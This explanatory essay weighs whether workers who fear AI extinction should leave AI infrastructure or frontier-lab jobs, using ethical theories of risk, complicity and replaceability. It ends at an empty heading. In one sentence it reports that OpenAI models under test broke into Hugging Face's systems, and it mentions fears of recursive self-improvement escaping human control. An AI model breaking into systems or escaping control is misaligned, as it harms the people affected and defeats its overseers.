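# Should workers who fear extinction from AI leave AI infrastructure companies? What ethical theories say

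## Who faces the choice, and what they can choose

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and are called frontier developers. A much larger industry of AI infrastructure companies supplies the chips, data centres, cloud capacity and electricity needed for training. Some people who work in these businesses believe that AI has a serious chance of killing all humans. They face the question of whether they may morally continue their work and, if not, what they ought to do. This question belongs to the ethics of employment and is related to older ones about chemists in weapons laboratories and engineers at arms makers.

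On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In a thread that NDTV reproduced almost in full, he wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities and keeps improving itself) and "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), and his post drew more than 115 million views.

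Coxon argued roughly as follows. The people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and they voice more fear in private than to the press. The systems they expect soon could hack anything and gain real power and resources. A private company should not take such a gamble on its own authority. Rushing alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour match what people want, would require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". Preventing a global race might require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, though, as The Next Web notes, he did not call it fake.

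He also addressed a reply he said was common, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" He said many OpenAI staff have not absorbed what is at stake. Anthropic staff, in his account, understand the stakes but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they conclude that they must build it first. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* gives two more reasons that developers offer. They say that the benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, outweigh the danger, and that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it.

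Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but conceded that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. In a follow-up post, which appears in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he rated the risk from present models as low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

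Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, although they fear much the same thing. They may disagree partly about the facts. Hubinger may think that having a careful developer in the race improves the odds of avoiding that outcome, and Coxon evidently doubts it. The rest of their disagreement is moral, so better forecasts would not settle it.

### How large a risk is serious

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of something that has never happened, not a measurement, as The Next Web rightly says. Many serious researchers give far lower estimates, some of them effectively zero. Surveys cover more opinions, though less precisely. Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers in 2024 for the latest survey from AI Impacts, a group that polls machine-learning researchers about the future of their field. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe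 disempowerment of the human species", according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. That wording includes a permanent loss of human power, so the result isn't an estimate for extinction alone. The survey also predates the 2026 events that alarmed Coxon, such as the July breach in which OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits reads those events differently. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), he says that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start, though he declined to predict the future.

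The dilemma arises for workers who have thought about the chance of extinction and put it at around one in ten, not for those who put it near zero. The moral question is what follows from that belief, taken as given. Taken at face value, a one-in-ten chance means 800 million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people now alive. A one-in-a-hundred chance would still mean 80 million, so the exact figure matters less than the public dispute over it suggests.

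### From the building site to the training run

Most people in AI infrastructure never work directly on a model, and their work could contribute to extinction only through the work of others. Construction crews pour the concrete for a data centre, install its electrical systems and set up its generators and cooling. Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs* explains that the finished building gives companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic the infrastructure they need for more powerful models. Chip companies design the processors that go inside. Cloud engineers connect thousands of these processors into a cluster that can work on a single job.

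Researchers then use the cluster for a training run, in which software adjusts a model's internal numbers over weeks or months until the model does well on the data. More compute (processing capacity) generally produces a more capable model. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28, 2026 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Hubinger fears that later models could be good enough at AI research to speed up the development of their successors until people can no longer control them.

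Some people at companies that supply AI infrastructure also believe AI could cause extinction, at least among the owners. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI supplies compute to Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, according to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026).

Four example workers show how closely a job can be tied to training a frontier model. A researcher who trains models at a frontier developer, as Coxon did, works directly on the training run. She picks the data or the method, and the resulting model is partly her work. A cluster engineer at a cloud company keeps the processors running and replaces the ones that fail. If a frontier developer is one of her customers, she is one step removed from the training run and may well know it, though her customers may also include banks and hospitals.

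The chip designer's work takes longer to affect AI development, because a design takes years to reach a data centre. Her work also has wider effects than that of the other workers. A faster chip helps every developer who buys it, careful or reckless, as well as weather forecasters and drug researchers.

Electricians who wire data centres are usually the furthest from AI training, but how far depends on the site. Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), outside Washington, does close to half its current work at data centres. Most of the data centres it has built serve cloud storage, banking and streaming (Hsu, 2026, *Union electricians welcome data center boom*), but it also has a $100 billion AI project ahead in southern Virginia. In Michigan, roughly 700 union tradespeople already work on a campus for OpenAI and Oracle, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over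 Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). An electrician there knows whose models the building is for. An electrician who wires a streaming company's servers can truthfully say that she has no part in a training run, but her union may offer her a job next year where she would.

### What infrastructure workers object to

Many workers do not object to what they are building. Jimmy Herrera, a fourth-year apprentice whom Hsu interviewed, earns $43 an hour before overtime, works 60 hours a week and is saving for a home for himself and his seven-year-old daughter. He knows that some people oppose the work, but he sees a career in it.

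Others have qualms. WIRED's *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts* describes electricians on a Reddit forum who wonder whether their labour makes them complicit in damage to local communities, and whether AI will put people out of work. Ryan, an IBEW member, can accept or refuse the jobs his union offers, and he avoids data centres. He would find it "really tough" to take a data centre job even after a long spell of unemployment. He distrusts the corporations and the political climate in which they operate, and he would also turn down work at a private prison. Another electrician, in the Midwest, worries about scams and corporate greed but took a pay cut to work in a data centre, reasoning that AI would be a major part of the future whatever he did.

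*On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (Labor Notes, 2026) reports more practical complaints from members of nine union locals: poor job conditions, lost worker power, higher utility bills, new members who learn too little, and the risk of their unions becoming pariahs in the community. Two of the members used pseudonyms because union officers do not want members to criticise the projects in public. In the power industry, Peter Tallcouch gave up a six-figure job at a clean-energy company after it began supplying AI data centres. In *AI's Data Center Boom Is Turning Career Choices Into An Ethical Minefield* (Ascott, 2026), he says the company had filed paperwork to reopen a retired coal plant.

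These objections are about the environment, communities, jobs and corporate power, not extinction. The idea of extinction has reached the wider argument over data centres. Erlich (2026) writes in *Construction's Data Center Gamble* that warnings from insiders about rogue AI models have "added fuel to the fire" of public opposition, but he is describing the public rather than construction workers.

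The known departures over catastrophic risk come from companies that develop AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to warn about the risk full-time. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, writing that the "world is in peril". It is hard to find a public case of an electrician, cluster engineer or chip designer who resigned over extinction. This is weak evidence that there are none, because people who leave quietly leave no record, and reporters who ask about water and power bills are unlikely to hear about extinction.

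The argument that the work will happen anyway appears in both settings. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, has answered critics of its dealings with technology companies by saying that the data centres would get built anyway, Fortune (2026) reported. Don Slaiman, an officer of Local 26, has argued that if unions refuse the work, the jobs will move to states where unions are weaker. Coxon challenged his former colleagues by asking whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

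### The options

Leaving and staying each come in several forms, and a worker can combine some of them.

- Stay and carry on as before.
- Change role. A pretraining researcher might move to safety research, or a cluster engineer to a team whose customers do not train frontier models.
- Refuse certain tasks and keep the job. Ryan does something close to this when he declines data-centre calls. It comes easier to a tradesman with a union hall behind him than to a chip designer whose employer has one main product.
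- Stay and donate part of the pay to people who work on reducing the risk.
- Object from within, alone or with colleagues. Sometimes this spills into the open: in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan, and signing it did not require them to quit.
- Disclose a danger or a wrong to people outside the chain of command who can act on it, such as a regulator. This is whistleblowing, and a worker can do it before or after leaving.
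- Leave quietly.
- Leave publicly, with reasons, as Coxon did.

Workers who leave can also return later. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit for alignment research. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, while saying he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", as Ghaffary reported.

### Four ways of judging them

Most arguments about these options draw on four families of ethical theory. Consequentialists judge an act only by its results, so a consequentialist electrician asks what would change if she left. If someone else would quickly take over her work, leaving would change little, and she might do more good by staying and donating some of her wages.

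Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results, because they break a duty or violate someone's rights. On this view, the researcher may have to stop training dangerous models even if a rival will train them a week later.

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Everyone the training run endangers has standing to object, and hardly any of them agreed to the risk. The worker can also object to a principle that would take away her livelihood for very little benefit.

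Virtue ethicists ask what an honest, brave and just person would do in this job. A chip designer who thinks her work may help end humanity, but finishes the next design without telling anyone about her fear, may lack courage or honesty, regardless of whether quitting would have changed anything.

Whether a worker may stay, whether she must leave, and which option is best are three separate questions, though people easily confuse them. The first two differ because there is more than one way to stay. It could be wrong for the cluster engineer to carry on as before but acceptable for her to stay and object, in which case she has no duty to leave. An option can also be the best one without being a duty. Many people admire someone who gives up a good living for a cause, but few blame everyone who doesn't. Strict consequentialists reject this distinction because they think the right act is whichever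 has the best results and anything less is wrong. Deontologists and contractualists usually accept it, so in their view it might be admirable for an electrician to leave but not wrong to stay.

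## The view that one must not take part

In *Good people refuse to do bad things*, the software engineer Antonin (2026) took Coxon's resignation as a model for his whole profession. He thinks engineers who build surveillance products, addictive algorithms or weapons all use the same excuse, that someone worse would do the job if they refused, and he rejects it. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum post addressed to laboratory staff, calls work on more capable models immoral and undemocratic and asks them to resign the same day.

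Both writers assert more than they argue, but the belief behind their posts is common. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi counts keeping the Mafia's books among the jobs that nobody should take, although accounting is a decent career. Hardly anyone thinks the accountant is excused because the Mafia could easily find another. Cholbi would also rule out any job that involves killing people, violating their rights or causing them significant harm.

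Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training ever more capable AI exposes everyone alive to a risk of death.
2. These people have not agreed to the risk, and it is too large to impose on them without their agreement.
3. The worker believes all this and knowingly contributes to the training.
4. Anyone who knowingly contributes to a wrong shares in wronging its victims.

It follows that the worker already wrongs everyone alive, even if AI never kills anybody and even if someone else is ready to take her job. On this argument, the wrong lies in contributing to the risk, so a cluster engineer could avoid it by moving to a team that serves hospitals. She would have to leave only if her employer had no such work for her.

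### Risking other people's lives

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström sees three differences between this driver and the head of a frontier developer, and thinks all three count against the developer: nobody can reliably estimate the risk from a new model, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver asks first while the developer does not. The comparison of stakes is less clear than he suggests, because a developer hopes to cure diseases and not merely to save five minutes, but the failure to ask still counts heavily against the developer.

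Some risks are too small to need anyone's permission. Häggström points out that crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and nobody should stay at home for that reason, so there must be a line somewhere. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure very seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute whether one may multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. A worker who puts the chance at one in ten can't rely on this doubt, because that probability isn't tiny.

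Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction, partly because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström replies that developers release one model after another. If each release carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

The first atomic test, in 1945, suggests that a risk can wrong people even if it never does any harm, though a sceptic may deny this. Before the test, three physicists at the Manhattan Project studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They found this very unlikely but wrote that further work was "highly desirable", and the test went ahead without it. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know it then. Anyone who thinks they gambled with the world thinks they did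 so at the moment of detonation, whatever happened next.

Driving is the harder comparison. Drivers risk strangers' lives every day without asking, and few people think they do wrong. By the World Health Organization's count, traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one in 7,000. A one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade comes to about 1% a year, some seventy times the risk from all the world's traffic. But the size of the risk alone isn't enough to make the argument, since people accept larger risks than this when they have surgery.

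Surgeons ask for consent, though, and neither drivers nor AI developers can ask everyone they put at risk. Häggström concedes that nobody could build a bridge if each person had a veto over every project that might affect her. For large projects, the consent that matters is therefore collective. Legislatures set speed limits, license drivers and require insurance, and voters can replace the legislators. For AI, Häggström would want elections in which the risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he saw no such elections in 2025. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the same complaint about consent.

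Traffic also differs from AI in who benefits. Almost everyone who bears the risk of traffic also travels by road or eats food that came by lorry. The benefits of AI may one day spread as widely, but its owners and staff benefit first, while people who have never used a computer bear the full risk. When a driver injures someone, the insurer pays. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that reasonable compensation is part of what victims of a risky but useful practice are owed. No AI company could pay compensation after an extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it.

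### Justifying the risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the best-known version of the theory, offers a way to weigh these differences. As Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, people compare the principles that everyone might adopt and ask what each individual could say against them. A person may object only to what a principle does to her, and she can't add up other people's objections. She also can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden someone else far more.

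Contractualists disagree about how to treat harms that may never happen. Ex post contractualists consider the outcomes a principle would produce and give a victim's objection its full weight. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects beforehand and discount the harm by its probability, so a 1% risk of death grounds an objection only a hundredth as strong as certain death would.

An example from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, which Suikkanen retells, supports judging ex post. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that hides one mine. Only you can clear it, but you would catch pneumonia doing so. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you. Judged ex ante, each labourer has a one in a hundred chance of that harm, so each one's objection is only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine there. That seems wrong, because one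 of them is certain to step on it.

Johann Frick's vaccination case favours the other side. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) values full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0, so a child can expect 8 from the first vaccine and 9.99 from the second. Every parent who cared only for her own child would pick the second. Ex post contractualists have to pick the first, because some children will almost certainly die from the second, and their objection to dying outweighs any child's objection to a paralysed leg. The same reasoning would apparently require them to forbid aviation, as Suikkanen notes, and driving too. Scanlon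 himself first held the ex post view but later changed his mind.

Rüger is not persuaded. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will shoot either at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving those hostages disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, so that you can't tell who is in the weak one, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist must then let one hostage die. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the boxes are see-through, and it is hard to disagree with him.

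For extinction risk, this dispute matters less than one would expect. In the minefield somebody is sure to come to serious harm, and among the vaccinated children somebody almost certainly will, though we don't know who. The ex post side relies mostly on that certainty. With AI, either everyone dies or nobody does, and a worker who puts the risk at one in ten thinks that most likely nobody will. But the ex ante view, which permits driving, already gives everyone alive an objection. On Rüger's scale, a 10% risk of death lowers a healthy person's expected score by one point. To make up for it, AI would have to raise her life from 10 to more than 11.1 if all went well. Suikkanen's compromise keeps the ex post view but lets people object to the risks they must live under as well as to the harms they suffer, so they would have a complaint even if the danger passed.

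But people's prospects differ. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure has little to lose and perhaps nine points to gain. If we go by the strongest individual objection, it may be the patient's objection to stopping AI rather than the healthy child's objection to continuing. A contractualist can answer that slower development and ordinary medical research might still help some patients, though not this one if he has a year to live. She can also say that a dying man has no claim to a cure if pursuing it means gambling with the life of his neighbour's child. Most people would agree, including, I suspect, most patients. But that answer relies on a distinction between harming people and failing to help them, which we can't get just by comparing burdens. To condemn the gamble, a contractualist needs some of the deontologist's belief that people have a right not to have their lives staked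 for others.

### What the worker's maxim is

Immanuel Kant reached similar conclusions by a different test. He asked people to act only on a maxim that they could will everyone to follow, where a maxim is the rule that connects what they do with why they do it. Some maxims fail because they would stop working if everyone followed them. For example, if everybody borrowed money on false promises, nobody would lend. Others fail because no rational person could want the world that would result.

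Suppose the researcher's maxim is to gamble with everyone's life, without asking, whenever the work is well paid and interesting. If everyone followed it, strangers would risk her life as freely as she risks theirs. She can't want that world, because she can't pursue any purpose if she is dead, so her maxim fails. If the electrician's maxim is to support her family by skilled, legal work, it passes, because everyone could follow it.

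The obvious objection is that the researcher's work is skilled and legal too. She might also say she is joining a dangerous project to make it safer. If every worried person did the same, every AI developer would have many careful people on its staff. They might make AI safer, or they might only finish it sooner, and whether she could want such a world depends on which of these would happen.

Kantians reply that a maxim must include the considerations that actually move the person. If the researcher would stay after learning that her presence made nothing safer, safety was never part of her maxim. Ryan, the electrician who avoids data centres and private prisons, cares what his buildings are for. Someone like him can't leave a building's purpose out of the description of his work when the customer is a frontier developer. An electrician who has never asked what a building is for can honestly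 leave it out, at least until she believes that the building might help to kill her children.

If everyone followed the maxim of doing harmful work whenever somebody else would do it anyway, the work would always get done, and each worker's excuse would be true only because the others relied on the same excuse.

### Sharing in a wrong that others commit

Häggström's charge is against frontier developers. An AI infrastructure company does not train models, so any wrong it does is mainly in helping the developers, and its employees contribute only indirectly, by helping the company. Whether they share the guilt depends on what makes someone complicit.

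Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, built his account in *Complicity* (2000) for cases in which no individual makes a difference. Some of the airmen who bombed Dresden could truthfully say their own plane did not change the number of dead. According to the quotations in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, he holds people accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make". They are accountable because they intend to do their part in something the group does together. If an airman shrugged off 35,000 deaths because his own bombs added none, he would seem morally defective even to people who agreed that they added none.

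In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin require less for complicity. They argue that one can be complicit without joining in, just as someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without becoming a Scout. On their account, a person is complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes to another's wrongdoing, and knows, or should have known, both that it contributes and that the other person is doing wrong. Being complicit means only that she has, in their words, "a case to answer", and she may have a good answer.

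How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her part, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the relation as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility multiplies all the other factors, so someone with no responsibility deserves no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it. A contribution counts for more if it is central to the wrong, close to it in the causal chain and hard to reverse. It need not be indispensable, so a back-up assassin is complicit even if the first one might have managed alone. People who jointly commit the wrong are worse than complicit. In a later précis, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora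 and Goodin call them co-principals, and each of them bears full responsibility for the wrong.

Catholic moral theologians have worked on the same problem for centuries, using a distinction that owes much to the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori. Formal cooperation means helping a wrongdoer while sharing his wrongful intention, and it is never permissible. Material cooperation means helping him without sharing that intention. It can be permissible if the helper's own act is innocent in itself and she has a serious enough reason. The graver the wrong and the more closely she is involved in it, the stronger her reason must be. A surgeon's assistant who performs part of a wrongful operation is an immediate material cooperator, and in grave matters most of these theologians judge her almost as severely as the surgeon. The hospital's cleaner cooperates only remotely, and her need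 for a wage is usually reason enough.

The alleged wrong is the gamble, and its purpose is to build a more capable model despite the danger. A researcher can share that purpose wholeheartedly, and so be a formal cooperator, while dreading extinction. If formal cooperation required wanting extinction, nobody would be a formal cooperator, because even the people who run frontier developers don't want humanity to die.

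The table shows how all three accounts apply to the example workers. The assumptions are that each worker puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and accepts that the developers do wrong by going ahead, and that the electrician works on a campus for a frontier developer.

| | Electrician | Cluster engineer | Chip designer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does she join in the training as a shared project? (Kutz's test) | Hardly; she and her crew share a building project | Partly, if she works with the developer's staff | Hardly; she shares a project with her design team | Yes |
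| Closeness to the training run | Several steps away, long before it starts | One step away, while it runs | Several steps and some years away | She carries it out |
| Size of contribution | Small | Moderate | Small for any one run, but it reaches every developer who buys the chip | Large |
| Knowledge of her part | Knows the customer, perhaps little about the model | Usually knows the customer | Knows the kind of customer, not the run | Knows the model and the plan |
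| Freedom to refuse | Depends on what other work her union hall has | Good | Good, though she may have to change employer | Very good |
| Purpose | Wages and a sound building | A reliable service | A faster chip | A more capable model |
| Kind of cooperation | Remote material | Proximate material | Remote material | Formal if she wants the gamble to go ahead, otherwise immediate material |
| Likely blame | Slight | Moderate | Slight to moderate | Heavy, perhaps as a co-principal |

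The formula assigns less blame to the electrician than to the researcher, even though they hold the same belief about AI. The training run is partly the researcher's own act, and she wants it to succeed. The electrician would do the same wiring for a bank, so her shared purpose is close to zero, which removes the second term. In the first term, her contribution and her freedom to refuse are both smaller than the researcher's. The status of her job plays no part, and an electrician who wanted superintelligence whatever the risk would deserve more blame than the table shows.

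The formula also doesn't clear her as easily as it seems to. It multiplies her small contribution by the badness of the wrong, and endangering eight billion people is about as bad as a wrong can be. The product of a very small number and a very large one could be any size, and nobody has units for these quantities, so "slight" is a judgement rather than a calculated result. I think the Catholic account handles her case better because it takes into account her reason for taking the job. A mortgage and a child are good reasons for remote cooperation but poor reasons for carrying out the training run, particularly for someone whom a dozen other employers would hire.

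### When the employer is doing no wrong

Researchers can be complicit only if their company does something wrong. Some developers believe that AI will be built whatever they do and that a careful company lowers the danger by taking part. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if such a company stays out and 8% if it takes part. Then taking part improves everyone's prospects, nobody has good grounds to reject a principle that permits it, and the company's researchers share in no wrong. This reply succeeds if the company is right about the numbers.

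AI developers know about the danger. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put the risk of disaster at between 10% and 25%. But each developer has reason to believe that its own influence is good. By Häggström's account, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have been sincere, but together they produced a race among four companies. A worker therefore can't simply adopt her employer's view of its own influence, and has to judge for herself whether the company makes extinction less likely.

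Infrastructure companies can rarely use this defence. A chip maker that sells to every developer can't claim to be the careful one, and neither can a cloud company that rents processors to anyone who pays. A chip designer is further from the training run than a researcher at a careful developer, but the researcher may have a defence that the designer lacks. A supplier could use a similar defence if it refused to sell to its most reckless customers.

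### How far complicity spreads

If the electrician is complicit, then perhaps so are the caterer who feeds her crew, the farmer who supplies the caterer, and everyone who pays for a chatbot. But if complicity extends to the whole economy, it gives nobody a reason to leave one job for another.

Katz, writing about consumers in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a harm even when so many other people buy the product that the purchase makes no difference. The same would go for the electrician's wiring. On his view, then, we can't stop the spread by saying that the training run would go ahead without such people and that they therefore cause nothing. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* applies the word "complicity" even to people who drive cars or use ordinary energy supplies, though they mean no harm,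 make no discernible difference and could hardly avoid it while living a normal life.

It seems better to accept that complicity spreads widely and to deny that this is absurd. The caterer must justify her work, but she can do so briefly by saying that she feeds people, would feed them anywhere, and is far removed from any model. The electrician needs a somewhat longer justification. A decision about work depends on whether the worker has a good justification, and the table suggests that fairly few lack one. They include researchers, many cluster engineers, and some chip designers, depending on whom their employers supply.

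A worker may also say that she never shared her employer's aims and worked only for the salary. On Kutz's account, this may help someone who merely supplies the project, but not someone who intentionally does her part in it, because a person can intentionally take part just for the money. Lepora and Goodin would still blame her, but less, because they think knowingly contributing is enough for blame. In Catholic terms, her cooperation becomes material rather than formal, and she has to show that her reason for it is good enough. The defence helps an electrician somewhat but a researcher very little, because the researcher's work is itself what she says she does not want.

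### Workers who do not believe in the danger

In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the industry, the writer urges critics to call AI researchers evil to their faces, arguing that nobody will take the warnings seriously otherwise. A man who works on model capabilities at Anthropic replied on the same forum that merely holding such a job usually breaks no moral rule, because the people who hold it don't think it does the harm their critics see in it. Another participant objected that not knowing the consequences doesn't always remove responsibility for them.

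Both have a point, and both fit Lepora and Goodin's condition that a person knew or should have known she was contributing to a wrong. A researcher who has read the arguments about extinction and rejected them after honest thought is not knowingly contributing to a wrong, even if she is mistaken. A researcher who has avoided the arguments because she likes her job is culpably ignorant. An electrician who has never come across them is neither knowingly contributing nor culpably ignorant, and few people would say she ought to have looked for them.

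The defence works only for people who do not share the belief. The Anthropic employee agreed that someone who held all his critic's beliefs and still took a typical job at a frontier developer would show a worse failure of character than someone who worked for a tobacco company. He thinks that his own work lowers the risk on balance, but he gives a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake.

Whether the argument applies to a worker therefore depends on what he believes about his own work as well as whether he believes in the danger. Hubinger believes in the danger, but he may also believe that his work reduces it. If so, the argument doesn't apply to him unless that second belief is wrong or careless. It applies fully to a cluster engineer who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, knows that her processors are training the next model, and has no particular reason to think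 that her customer is making anyone safer. She might say that she needs the job, but with her skills she could probably find another.

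## The view that only the difference one makes counts

The cluster engineer could also reply that if she left, somebody else would keep the processors running and the training run would finish on the same day. For a consequentialist, this could settle the question. A consequentialist judges her choice by its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between the future in which she stays and the one in which she leaves.

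The comparison has to include everything that would change if she left. Her employer might replace her with someone better or worse at the job, or might not replace her at all, and she would do something else with her time. The harm she is most likely to do by staying is acceleration, which means that dangerously capable AI arrives sooner and people have less time to learn how to make it safe.

### The replaceability argument

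Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do a job equally well if its holder left. People used it as an excuse long before AI. "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", a 1975 essay by the philosopher Jonathan Glover (cited here in Polish translation, Glover 2003), describes a scientist who develops chemical weapons. He agrees that his country should not be doing this research but says, truthfully, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover remarks that there is always somebody willing to run a gas chamber, so the excuse would cover that job too. Few people accept it there, but he thinks anyone who judges acts by their results will find it very hard to refute.

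In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) bases a theory of career choice partly on the same idea. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone nearly as good, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie would then make a difference of one life a week.

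MacAskill applies the same subtraction to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Another engineer would have taken the job, so the company emits no more carbon dioxide than it would have without her, and perhaps slightly less, because she cares about the climate and most applicants don't. Nobody is worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill thinks that if the victims of climate change understood this, they would ask her to take the job.

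He admits that some harmful jobs are harder to defend in this way. A trader who speculates on wheat may hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt, so some of her victims can complain that they would have been fine without her. This difficulty doesn't arise with extinction, because whoever does the job endangers the same eight billion people.

MacAskill ranks careers by how much good they do and leaves open what anyone is obliged to do. He excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man and concentration camp guard. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a blog post on practical ethics, denies that he can draw this line. It argues that if a job is acceptable whenever an equally able and less scrupulous person would otherwise take it, then dealing drugs and dropping a nuclear bomb are acceptable too. Part of MacAskill's answer is that a morally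 sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work, and that it would ruin her influence on others. The post's counterexample is Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, who built houses and schools and probably thought himself a national hero.

In the comments, Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a better distinction. Reprehensible jobs involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights, while replaceability may excuse jobs that do harm only indirectly. This distinction helps the electrician more than the researcher. If people have a right not to have their lives risked for the sake of others, and training a dangerous model violates that right, then the researcher's job belongs in the same category as the hit man's, and she can't excuse it by saying she is replaceable. So a worker can't use replaceability to refute the view that one must not take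 part, because the excuse works only if she has already rejected that view.

### How far workers are replaceable

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit MacAskill co-founded to advise people on how to do good with their careers, relied on replaceability in its early years more than it later wished. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd, also a co-founder, apologised for having sometimes presented the idea too simply. Because of replaceability, a worker's real effect is smaller than it looks, he wrote, but half of a great harm is still a great harm. An employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, and the person who gets an offer is usually the best candidate, so the next one would get less done.

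Hiring a replacement also affects other employers, because each replacement leaves a gap somewhere else, which another person then fills. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the Iteration Effect. If the cluster engineer's successor comes from a hospital's computing department, the AI industry has as many engineers as before. But if he comes from another cloud company that also serves frontier developers, and that company can't replace him, the industry is still one engineer short.

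The career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI. An offer from a frontier developer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, her skill increases the harm. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent, so each extra hire increases the amount of work done.

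The guide is about frontier developers, and its two points apply unevenly to infrastructure workers. A gifted chip designer may produce a chip that her replacement could not. An electrician's extra skill hardly matters in this respect, because the wiring only has to pass inspection, and better wiring doesn't make a model more capable. But a shortage of electricians can delay a building just as a shortage of researchers can delay a model.

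### An illustrative estimate

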